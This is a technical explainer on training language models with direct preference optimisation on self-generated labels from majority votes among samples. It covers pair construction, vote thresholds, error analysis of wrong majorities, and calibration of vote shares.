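# Direct preference optimisation on self-generated labels: weighting pairs by agreement among samples

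## How a model can be trained on its own preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison has a prompt and two responses, one labelled better and one labelled worse, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. RLHF fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, whereas DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

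In the original setting, people supplied the labels. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and on a hard mathematical problem people have to work through the solution before they can say which response is right. Several groups have therefore let the model being trained produce its own labels. Many of these labels are wrong, and standard DPO cannot account for that.

### From a comparison to a loss

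A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Learning from such pairs requires some account of how comparisons come out, and DPO takes over an old one, the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, and chess ratings rest on the same formula. Every item has a numerical score r, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

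P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%, and the chance approaches but never reaches 100% as the lead grows.

For language models the items are responses and the score is a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model π with the highest average reward, minus β times its distance from a reference model π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) The best model under that goal has a known form. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues ran this formula backwards.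 Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So Z(x) cancels. The difference in reward is βg, with

g = log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

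The probability that the chosen response wins is then σ(βg), and the DPO loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(βg).

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the quantity g the DPO margin in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. It measures how much the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses has changed since the start of training. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and training changes these to −37 and −39. The chosen response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 1, so g = 4, even though the rejected response was initially more probable.

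The number β converts a margin into a probability. With β = 0.5, the margin of 4 gives σ(2), or 0.88, and a loss of 0.13. With β = 0.1, the same margin gives only 0.60 and a loss of 0.51, so the model has to move further from the reference before the loss becomes small. At the first step the two models are identical, so g is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Keeping the model close to the reference also helps preserve variety in what it writes, which is important here because a vote among samples is informative only while the samples can differ.

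The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one response is preferred to another, and DPO can fit that probability when the data contain repeated comparisons. If seventy out of a hundred people prefer the first of two responses, the dataset can include seventy pairs in that order and thirty in the reverse, and the total loss is lowest where σ(βg) = 0.7. When a pair appears only once, its loss keeps falling as g grows, so DPO treats the chosen response as better with probability one.

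### Labels without human judges

The most direct substitute for a human judge is the model itself. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to a prompt, grades them, and trains on pairs selected by grade. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did this with Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. They sampled four responses to each prompt and had the model grade each out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Because grades vary between attempts, they averaged three for each response. The highest-graded response became the chosen one and the lowest-graded the rejected one, and they discarded pairs with equal grades. A round of DPO on 3,964 pairs raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of general instructions from 9.9% to 15.4%, and another round on 6,942 pairs raised it to 20.4%.

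Performance improved in most task categories, but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in mathematics for existing self-rewarding methods generally. The likely cause is the grading. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which language models struggled to tell whether their own solutions to complex problems were correct.

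Solutions to such problems end in a short final answer, and a program can check whether two answers match, so a vote can replace a grade. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method, called self-consistency, as a way of answering questions. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many solutions, and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, give an example in which a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and tips 20%. Two of three sampled solutions reach $108 by slightly different routes, while the third forgets the appetiser and reaches $96, so the vote returns $108.

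Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several samples, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The much smaller UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3%. A vote can only pick among answers the model already gives, so a weak model gains little from it in absolute terms.

Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's probability for the whole solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The probabilities of different solutions were too close together to separate right from wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, over eight models and five benchmarks, and reports that none significantly improved on a plain majority. These experiments concern how to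 pick an answer, not how much a training pair should count, but they suggest that it is hard to improve on the number of samples behind an answer by using the model's own confidence.

Self-consistency in this form leaves the model unchanged, and every new question requires another 40 samples. Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and, without using an answer key, trained PaLM-540B to imitate those that ended in the majority answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting used both before and after training. Imitation makes no use of the solutions that lost the vote, but they can serve as rejected responses in preference pairs.

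### When agreement is evidence

The case for trusting a vote rests on a hypothesis from Wang, Wei and colleagues that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree with each other. If that holds, the most common answer can be right even when most samples are wrong. For example, if a model answers correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, so the correct answer is four times as common as any of them.

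Measurements on math and logic problems broadly support this. Huang and colleagues found that answers to the GSM8K training questions were more often correct when they had a larger share of the votes. Prasad and colleagues measured the association between votes and correctness with Somers' D, a rank statistic that is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.92 on the ZebraLogic puzzles, and 0.68 on MATH, a set of competition problems that were much harder for the model.

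Majority voting lowers accuracy when the errors are concentrated on a single wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among nine samples is right only 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 2%. More samples make the vote more likely to match the population majority, which is the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues stress that no number of samples can correct a population majority that is wrong.

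Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took questions that models had answered wrongly, drew fifteen further samples for each, and counted an error as self-consistent if all fifteen repeated it. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The sampling temperature, which controls how much samples vary, was a fairly low 0.5, and this favours repetition. Even so, the trend with size gives reason to doubt that better models will remove the problem. A detector that treats disagreement among samples as a sign of error worked well on the varied errors but performed roughly at chance, or below it, on the self-consistent ones.

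These errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model could therefore expose many errors that further samples from the first model could not.

Majority voting can be less accurate than a single sample when a model's errors concentrate on the same answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems in its tests, and that the level of agreement was not a useful guide to which problems to leave out. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), where the task is to check mathematical solutions step by step, voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered problems from 76.3% to 32.0%. Longer reasoning is not a simple fix, because it makes errors less frequent but more concentrated, according to *Reasoning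 Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treats consensus as a usable training signal that gives no independent guarantee of correctness.

### Five to three and seven to one

Agreement is thus imperfect evidence, and DPO does not account for how much of it there is. Suppose a model draws eight samples for each of two prompts, and each set contains only two different answers. The vote is 5 to 3 on the first prompt and 7 to 1 on the second. Each prompt yields one pair, in which the chosen response has the majority answer and the rejected response has the minority answer. The loss for each pair is −log σ(βg), which has no term for the vote.

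The first vote is much less secure than the second. If the model's long-run rates match the observed shares, a fresh draw of eight samples would put the other answer ahead 14% of the time on the first prompt and produce a tie 21% of the time. On the second prompt, the other answer would lead in about 0.1% of draws. Agreement varies at least this much across real prompts. When Wang, Wang and colleagues drew 32 samples from a small Qwen mathematics model for each of 83 competition problems, the answers ranged from nearly unanimous to badly fragmented.

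Human labels raise the same difficulty. Datasets of human preferences often record how many people voted each way, but *VPO* (2024) objects that training methods usually drop the count and assign the winner a probability of one. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues more generally that DPO cannot reflect finer differences between the responses in a pair because it assumes binary preferences. Unlike human voters, who may bring different backgrounds to a question, samples that vote on a pair all come from one model and share its misconceptions.

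Training can weight each pair by how strongly the peer samples (the other responses drawn for the same prompt) agree, so that a pair from a 7-to-1 vote has more influence than one from a 5-to-3 vote. One way is to multiply the pair's loss by a weight w, as Prasad and colleagues do in self-consistency preference optimisation (ScPO).

Another option is to replace the certain label with a soft label p, the probability that the chosen response is the better one. The loss becomes −p log σ(βg) − (1 − p) log σ(−βg), which reduces to ordinary DPO when p = 1. Where several annotators have judged the same pair, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates p by averaging their votes. Averaging over the model's samples in the same way would give 5/8 and 7/8 for the two prompts above. However, these are shares of the model's answers, and they match the probability of being right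 only to the extent that the model's errors are spread across different answers.

The table sets out the notation, with the values for the two votes. The last two rows give the values that ordinary DPO implies.

| Symbol | Meaning | Vote of 5 to 3 | Vote of 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Number of samples for the prompt | 8 | 8 |
| V(y⁺) | Votes for the chosen response: samples with the same final answer, itself included | 5 | 7 |
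| V(y⁻) | Votes for the rejected response, counted the same way | 3 | 1 |
| V(y⁺)/k | Vote share of the chosen answer | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻))/k | Vote margin | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| w | Pair weight | 1 | 1 |
| p | Soft label | 1 | 1 |

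## Building preference pairs from sampled answers

A vote of 5 to 3 or 7 to 1 depends on earlier choices about which prompts to use, how many responses to draw, how to compare their answers, and which two responses to keep. Prasad and colleagues set out these choices for ScPO in the procedure below, and several later methods change only a step or two of it.

1. Collect prompts without answers, or have a model write new ones.
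2. Draw k responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and group the responses that share one.
4. Count the votes for each group.
5. Take a random response from the largest group as the chosen one, and a random response from the smallest group as the rejected one.
6. Drop the prompt if the largest group falls short of a vote threshold, written τ.

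### Prompts without answers

For mathematics, Prasad and colleagues started with about 6,700 training problems each from GSM8K and MATH, ignored the answers, and trained the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. To get more problems, they showed the instruction-tuned version four examples and asked for one more of similar difficulty. For ZebraLogic, they had the model rewrite existing puzzles, for example by changing a puzzle about three people's favourite drinks into one about three other people's favourite foods.

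Some earlier methods had the model write a problem and its correct answer together. ScPO needs only the problem, which gives the model more freedom in what it writes. Some of the generated problems are unanswerable, but the vote threshold can filter them out because sampled answers to them are unlikely to agree.

Generated problems matter most where the model is weak. In the first round on GSM8K, 5,300 of the original problems passed the threshold, and Prasad and colleagues added no generated ones. On MATH, only about 600 original problems passed, and 1,200 generated problems made up the remaining two thirds of the training set.

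### How many samples, and how varied

Prasad and colleagues drew eight samples per problem in mathematics and sixteen in ZebraLogic, where the answer is a whole table and two samples seldom match exactly. They also measured how the number of samples affects the association between votes and correctness. On GSM8K, Somers' D was 0.39 with two samples, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. On ZebraLogic, it rose from 0.66 with two samples to 0.92 with eight, and barely changed with more. The association is weaker with very few samples because few answers get more than one vote. Prasad and colleagues stayed with eight in mathematics to save computation, though the GSM8K figures suggest that sixteen would have produced somewhat better labels.

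Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. With eight samples, the less common answer wins the vote 6% of the time and ties 14% of the time. With 16, these figures fall to 3% and 5%, and with 32 both are below 1%. Wang, Wang and colleagues drew 32 samples per prompt in their main experiments. When they compared 16, 32 and 64 on a small Qwen mathematics model, drawing more samples gave steadier labels and a steadier rise in accuracy during training.

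The sampling temperature has to be high enough for the samples to disagree sometimes. Prasad and colleagues used 0.7. The exact value is probably not critical for finding the majority answer, because Wang, Wei and colleagues found self-consistency robust to the temperature and other sampling settings on Google's LaMDA-137B. Temperature matters more for finding a rejected response. As training makes a model more consistent, all eight samples may share one answer, so Prasad and colleagues drew eight more at a temperature of 1.2 to look for a different one.

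Changing the prompt can also vary the answers. *CALM* (2025) asks the same question in several languages and takes a vote across all the answers. It then translates the chosen response into the language of the rejected one, so that language alone does not distinguish them.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The vote counted only the second answers. They compared DPO on pairs from this debate with DPO on pairs from an ordinary vote. The ordinary version is close to ScPO without its weights. Across four small models, debate pairs raised accuracy on MATH by 7 to 17 points and ordinary pairs by 0 to 4. On GSM8K, debate pairs raised it by 4 to 24 points and ordinary pairs by 2 to 16. Better labels may not explain the whole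 difference, because the debate version also included the other copies' reasoning in the training prompts. The three final votes are also less independent than three separate samples, since each copy has read the others' reasoning.

### Reading and grouping the answers

To count votes, a program must find the final answer in each response. ScPO therefore prompts the model to put it on a new line after a row of hash marks for GSM8K and inside a box for MATH. The program should also convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, as *PaceReasoner* (2026) does. Otherwise "12" and "$12.00" would count as different answers, and the majority would look smaller than it is. Worse, a response ending in "$12.00" could be rejected in a pair whose chosen response ends in "12".

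Responses with no readable answer need a separate rule. They are common in small models. In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, which limited responses to 256 tokens, 13.8% of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses on GSM8K were unreadable before training. If such a response counts as a group of one, it may become the rejected response, and training on the pair then teaches the model to finish in the right format. This is useful at first but has little to do with reasoning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains a model to write wrong solutions for use as rejected responses, excludes malformed ones because the model could otherwise produce wrong answers simply by breaking the format.

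Responses can also be weighted instead of each counting once. After the first training step, Wang, Wang and colleagues score each response by how much the latest update raised its log-probability, then pick the answer whose responses have the highest total score. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave 45.8% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, against 44.6% with plain counting. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set, it gave 73.3% against 71.4%. These are small gains from one model, and plain counting remains the simpler default.

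### One prompt, five sets of pairs

Suppose the prompt is "Three pens cost $2. How much do 18 pens cost?" and the model draws eight samples. Five reach $12, which is correct. Two reach $36 by treating $2 as the price of one pen, and one reaches $27 by multiplying by 3/2 instead of 2/3.

ScPO pairs one of the five $12 responses with the $27 response. A variant could instead use a response with the runner-up answer, $36, as the rejected one. Other methods make several pairs from the same vote. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) pairs each dissenting response with a random response from the majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues form eight random pairs of winners and losers, and Samanta and colleagues use every possible winner-loser pair.

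| Rule | Pairs from a vote of 5, 2 and 1 | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group against smallest (Prasad and colleagues) | 1: $12 over $27 | 0.5 |
| Largest group against runner-up | 1: $12 over $36 | 0.375 |
| Each dissenting response against a random majority response (Kulkarni) | 3: two reject $36, one rejects $27 | 0.375 or 0.5 |
| Eight random pairs (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 8: on average about five reject $36 and three reject $27 | 0.375 or 0.5 |
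| Every majority response against every dissenting response (Samanta and colleagues) | 15: ten reject $36, five reject $27 | 0.375 or 0.5 |

More pairs make fuller use of the samples, but they can also give the least reliable votes the most influence. Under Kulkarni's rule, a vote of 4 to 3 produces three pairs, while a vote of 6 to 1 produces only one. Using every combination of chosen and rejected answers has the same effect, with 16 pairs from a 4-to-4 split and seven from a vote of 7 to 1. Averaging the loss within each prompt, as Samanta and colleagues do, removes this imbalance, and taking only one pair per prompt avoids it.

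### The rarest answer or the runner-up

If votes track correctness, the rarest answer is the safest to reject because it is the least likely to be right. Rejecting the runner-up is riskier because the correct answer may well be in second place when the majority is wrong. If the vote on the pens had been five for $36, two for $12 and one for $27, the runner-up rule would have trained the model to prefer $36 over the correct answer, $12. The ScPO rule would have paired $36 with $27, which does less damage because both are wrong.

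The argument for using the runner-up as the rejected answer is that the model may learn more from a common mistake than from a rare one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* supports this, warning that obviously flawed reasoning doesn't challenge the model enough. However, its method relies on knowing that the rejected solutions are wrong. When its experiments allowed correct answers among them, preference learning effectively collapsed. There is no guarantee that the rejected answers are wrong when a model labels its own pairs.

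Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 200 responses to each general instruction, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Drawing more samples brought no steady improvement and often made the trained model worse. They then trained 84 models on pairs from different points in the range of scores. Training usually worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing a response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one two below gave a win rate of 48.2% on a general benchmark, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairs whose two responses had similar scores did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% in one case.

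Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples, however many they have drawn in total. If this also holds for votes, the rarest of eight answers should be a reasonable one to reject, and the rarest answer would be too extreme mainly with 32 or 64 samples.

The choice between the two rules may have only a modest effect on what the model learns. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that performance changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the chosen ones fixed, while improving the chosen responses helped consistently. Both rules take the chosen response from the same group, so the lower risk of rejecting a correct answer is a good reason to use the rarest answer as the rejected response. But none of these experiments compares the two rules on pairs labelled by vote.

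### Ties and unanimous votes

When two answers tie for first place, the vote doesn't determine which one to prefer. In a 4-to-4 split, ScPO would pair the two tied answers, but its weighted loss would give the pair zero weight. *PaceReasoner* likewise assigns zero confidence when the two leading answers tie. Wang, Wang and colleagues choose the winner by a fixed rule, while Samanta and colleagues pick at random. With only three voters, random picks can decide many of the labels. Before training, all three copies of the small Qwen model gave different answers on 45.6% of GSM8K problems, so the labels for those problems were chosen by chance. Ties for last place matter less, because any of the tied answers can be the rejected one, as with the three single responses in a vote of 5, 1, 1 and 1.

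A prompt whose samples all give the same answer yields no pair, because there is no other answer to reject. How often this happens depends heavily on k, the number of samples per prompt. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, eight samples all agree 43% of the time, sixteen agree 19% of the time, and 32 agree 3% of the time. Skipping the prompt loses little training signal if the shared answer is right, and avoids a bad label if it is wrong.

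The extra samples at a temperature of 1.2 weaken this protection. If all eight ordinary samples give the same wrong answer and one extra sample gives the correct one, the new pair trains the model against the correct answer because it is rarer. Extra sampling is therefore safest on tasks where the model's unanimous answers are nearly always right.

### How large a majority to require

A strict threshold leaves fewer but more reliable pairs. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH by training the same model with four thresholds. The accuracy gap in the table is the percentage of chosen responses that are correct minus the same percentage for rejected responses. Before training, the model's test accuracy was 14.46%.

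| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1k | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.44% |
| 0.3k | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.34% |
| 0.5k | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.36% |
| 0.7k | 6 | 700 | 68 | 14.76% |

The best threshold required half the votes. The pens prompt, with five votes out of eight, would pass it but fail the strictest one. Prasad and colleagues suspect that fewer than 700 pairs are too few and too alike to train a model of this size.

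A rough calculation supports that explanation. The two responses in a pair have different answers, so at most one of them is correct. Multiplying the number of pairs by the accuracy gap therefore gives the surplus of correctly ordered pairs over reversed ones. This assumes that the gap is the same for generated problems, which have no answer key. The surplus is about 1,200 at the lowest threshold, 1,060 at the second, 1,030 at the third and 480 at the highest. Raising the threshold from 0.1k to 0.5k removed almost 5,000 pairs but reduced the surplus only slightly, while raising it further to 0.7k cut the surplus by about half.

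The fall at 0.7k is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test problems. The advantage of 0.5k over 0.3k is less certain, because it is 1.0 point and the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points with 5,000 test problems.

Kulkarni's experiment used a much easier task. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model classified product attributes from photographs, such as the pattern on a suitcase, using a list of allowed values. After training on a small labelled set, it was right 75.1% of the time. Kulkarni then drew seven samples at a temperature of 1 for each example from 5,000 unlabelled product listings, and ran DPO with four cut-offs on the share of samples that agreed.

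| Cut-off | Votes needed out of 7 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 83.1% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 82.5% |

A bare majority again worked best, although the other three settings were close to one another and all four were far above the starting point. At the strictest cut-off, only 6-to-1 votes are usable, because unanimous votes yield no pair, and each usable vote supplies a single pair. This restriction lowers accuracy much as having less data does. With the cut-off at 0.5, accuracy was 81.6% with 1,000 listings and 83.6% with 2,000, and the strictest cut-off on all 5,000 gave a result between the two.

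The strictest setting kept most of the gain on product attributes but lost nearly all of it on MATH, probably because a model that is usually right produces many more strong majorities, and so more pairs, than one that solves a seventh of the problems. Half the votes is a sensible starting threshold for both tasks, but a harder task may need a lower one. On ZebraLogic, Prasad and colleagues required only two matching answers out of sixteen in the first round, then raised the threshold in the second, once the model had become more consistent.

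Choosing the threshold can still require an answer key. Prasad and colleagues built their pairs without one, but they set the threshold at half the votes by checking accuracy on about 800 held-out problems with known answers.

A threshold on the leading answer's vote share does not account for how close the second answer is. A 4-to-4 tie and a vote of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 both give the top answer half the votes, but only the second has a clear winner. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore assigns a positive label only when the leading answer has both a minimum share and a minimum lead over the runner-up. *CoAct* (2026) still uses prompts below the threshold, sending those with the least agreement to an outside annotator.

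## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

A vote threshold removes the pairs with the weakest votes, but many of the remaining pairs are still faulty. In a reversed pair, the rejected response is right and the chosen one is wrong. In a both-wrong pair, the label ranks one wrong response above another. A pair can also contain two responses with correct final answers but reasoning of unequal quality, and the answers alone cannot show which response is better.

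### Reversed, both wrong or both right

Pairs with two right answers are rare when votes supply the labels, because the chosen and rejected responses must have different answers. They arise mainly when the program fails to match two forms of the same answer. Pairs that reward bad reasoning are harder to spot, because they can still count as correctly ordered. On the pens problem, for example, ScPO might choose a response that reached $12 through two mistakes that cancel out.

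Research on human labels often considers only flipped labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume that an annotator has a true preference, which a distraction may flip. If p is the true chance that one response wins and ε is the chance of a flip, that response wins in the recorded data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). They let ε vary from pair to pair because some comparisons are harder than others. This approach does not treat pairs in which both answers are wrong as a separate case, though such pairs may be the most common fault when a model votes on a hard problem.

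Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one common mistake 40% of the time, and rare mistakes, no two alike, the remaining 30%. The table shows the results for eight samples, with ties broken at random.

| Rejected answer | Correctly ordered | Both wrong | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| Runner-up | 37% | 20% | 44% |

Both rules choose the same response, so they produce the same number of correct pairs. They differ when the common mistake gets the most votes, because the right answer is then probably the runner-up. Rejecting the rarest answer turns most of the reversed pairs into pairs where both answers are wrong. This doesn't work when only two answers are possible, because every wrong majority then produces a reversed pair.

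The accuracy gaps that Prasad and colleagues measured on MATH suggest that pairs with two wrong answers were common there too. The gap is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones. With the lowest threshold, it was 18 points. An eight-sample vote by the same untrained model was right on 18.2% of the test problems. If the training problems were about as hard, very few pairs were reversed and roughly four fifths had two wrong answers. With the threshold at half the votes, the gap was 57 points, so at least 57% of those pairs were in the right order. If 3% were reversed, 37% had two wrong answers.

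The same pattern appears when votes supply rewards for single responses. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a response for matching the majority answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the majority was right only 16.6% of the time, but 71.7% of the rewards were correct. This is because most wrong responses differed from the wrong majority and so correctly earned nothing. If a preference pair sets one of these responses against one that matches the wrong majority, the rejected response is labelled correctly but the chosen one is not.

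A pair of wrong answers may still carry useful information if the chosen answer is closer to the truth. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) studies such pairs by having language models judge which of two wrong answers is less wrong. The judgements often changed when the two answers swapped places, with GPT-4o keeping the same preference in 60% of cases and Llama 3 8B in 29%. A vote does not measure closeness to the truth, so any useful ordering of two wrong answers is incidental.

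### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

A label can be wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because a small set of samples happened to favour a different answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues separate these errors for a problem with two possible answers. Let m be the number of independent samples (the k of ScPO), with m odd so that ties cannot occur, and let ρ be the chance that one sample is right. Three further quantities describe the vote:

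- B is 1 if the population majority is wrong, which happens when ρ is below 1/2, and 0 if it is right.
- V is the chance that the majority among the m samples differs from the population majority.
- U is the chance that the label is wrong.

The exact relation between them is

U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V)

When the population majority is right, the label is wrong only if the samples differ from it, so U = V. When the population majority is wrong, the label is wrong unless the samples differ from it, so U = 1 − V. Sampling variation therefore adds label errors in the first case and removes them in the second.

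Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives a bound on V:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, and faster when ρ is far from 1/2. With nine samples, the majority is right 73% of the time if ρ = 0.6 and 27% of the time if ρ = 0.4. More samples help only when ρ = 0.6.

| Samples | Label wrong, ρ = 0.6 | Label wrong, ρ = 0.4 | Bound on V |
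|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 98% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | 61% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 13% |

V is the same in both cases and equals the figure in the ρ = 0.6 column, so the bound is loose. The bound requires 150 samples to guarantee that V is below 5%, whereas about 65 are enough in practice. It is useful for showing the shape of the curve but not for choosing a sample size.

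A real training set mixes both kinds of prompt. If 80% of the prompts have ρ = 0.6 and 20% have ρ = 0.4, the overall share of wrong labels is 44% with one sample, 36% with nine and 21% with 101. It can never fall below 20%, the share of prompts whose population majority is wrong. More samples reduce the overall share but make the labels on those prompts steadily worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues also bound the trained model's error against the true preferences. Their bound includes the average rate of wrong labels, and this term does not shrink as the number of pairs grows.

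We also can't tell from the votes which prompts belong to that fifth. On a prompt with ρ = 0.9 and on one with ρ = 0.1, the leading answer typically gets about 90% of the votes, and the chance of any given split is identical. The only difference is whether the right or the wrong answer tends to lead, and judging that takes outside knowledge. A high vote share is therefore good evidence that more sampling would give the same answer, but by itself it is no evidence that the answer is right. In one training run by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the average vote share approached 100% while nearly all the labels were wrong.

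The model's confidence in its final answer does not solve the problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports this for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model was typically just as certain in samples that disagreed with the majority, with odds of at least hundreds of millions to one in favour of the letter it gave. Across the whole benchmark, it was slightly more confident in correct samples than in incorrect ones, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which are the ones a preference label has to choose between.

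With more than two possible answers, ρ no longer determines how often the labels are wrong, because that also depends on how the mistakes are spread across the wrong answers. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which nine responses vote, drawn from a pool of 20 that contains eight right ones. Voting is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. The model's accuracy on a single sample is 40% in either case, so a practitioner who measured only that accuracy would not know how good the labels are.

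### Votes against a reward model

A reward model could supply the labels instead. Prasad and colleagues compared voting with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, by checking the pairs from each against the correct answers. ArmoRM produced more reversed pairs on GSM8K, MATH and ZebraLogic. Voting produced more ties, where both responses had the same number of votes, but these do little harm because ScPO gives them zero weight. On ZebraLogic, the share of pairs in the right order was 12.3 percentage points higher with voting than with ArmoRM.

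ArmoRM's training data included problems from GSM8K and MATH but no ZebraLogic puzzles, which probably explains why voting had such a clear advantage on ZebraLogic. Voting can work without prior training on a task, as long as the model solves it often enough for the correct answer to get the most votes.

The models trained on these labels mostly rank in the same order. After one round, test accuracy on GSM8K was 61.0% with ScPO and 48.7% with ArmoRM's labels. On ZebraLogic it was 17.0% with ScPO and 11.3% with ArmoRM's labels, slightly below the starting point of 11.6%. On MATH, however, ArmoRM's labels were slightly ahead after one round, at 18.1% against 17.4%, and ScPO led only after a second, at 19.7% against 18.1%. ArmoRM could label 6,400 MATH problems in the first round, while only 1,800 passed ScPO's vote threshold, so having more problems may have made up for less accurate labels.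 ScPO also weighted its pairs, so the accuracies do not measure the effect of the labels alone.

### Whether a vote share is a probability

Prasad and colleagues attribute much of ScPO's success to a correlation of about 0.8 between vote shares and accuracy, which is the average of the Somers' D values for the three datasets. They computed it over the most common and the least common responses together. Rare answers to these problems are nearly always wrong, so part of the association comes from the easy distinction between common and rare answers. Somers' D also uses only the order of the vote counts, so it cannot show whether an answer with six votes out of eight is right 75% of the time.

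That stronger property is calibration. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains it with a four-option question whose vote shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The shares are calibrated if, among all questions with this split, the four options are correct 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. Calibrated shares would also give the rate of each fault directly. If a pair prefers the 60% option to one of the 10% options, the order would be correct 60% of the time and reversed 10% of the time, and both options would be wrong the remaining 30%.

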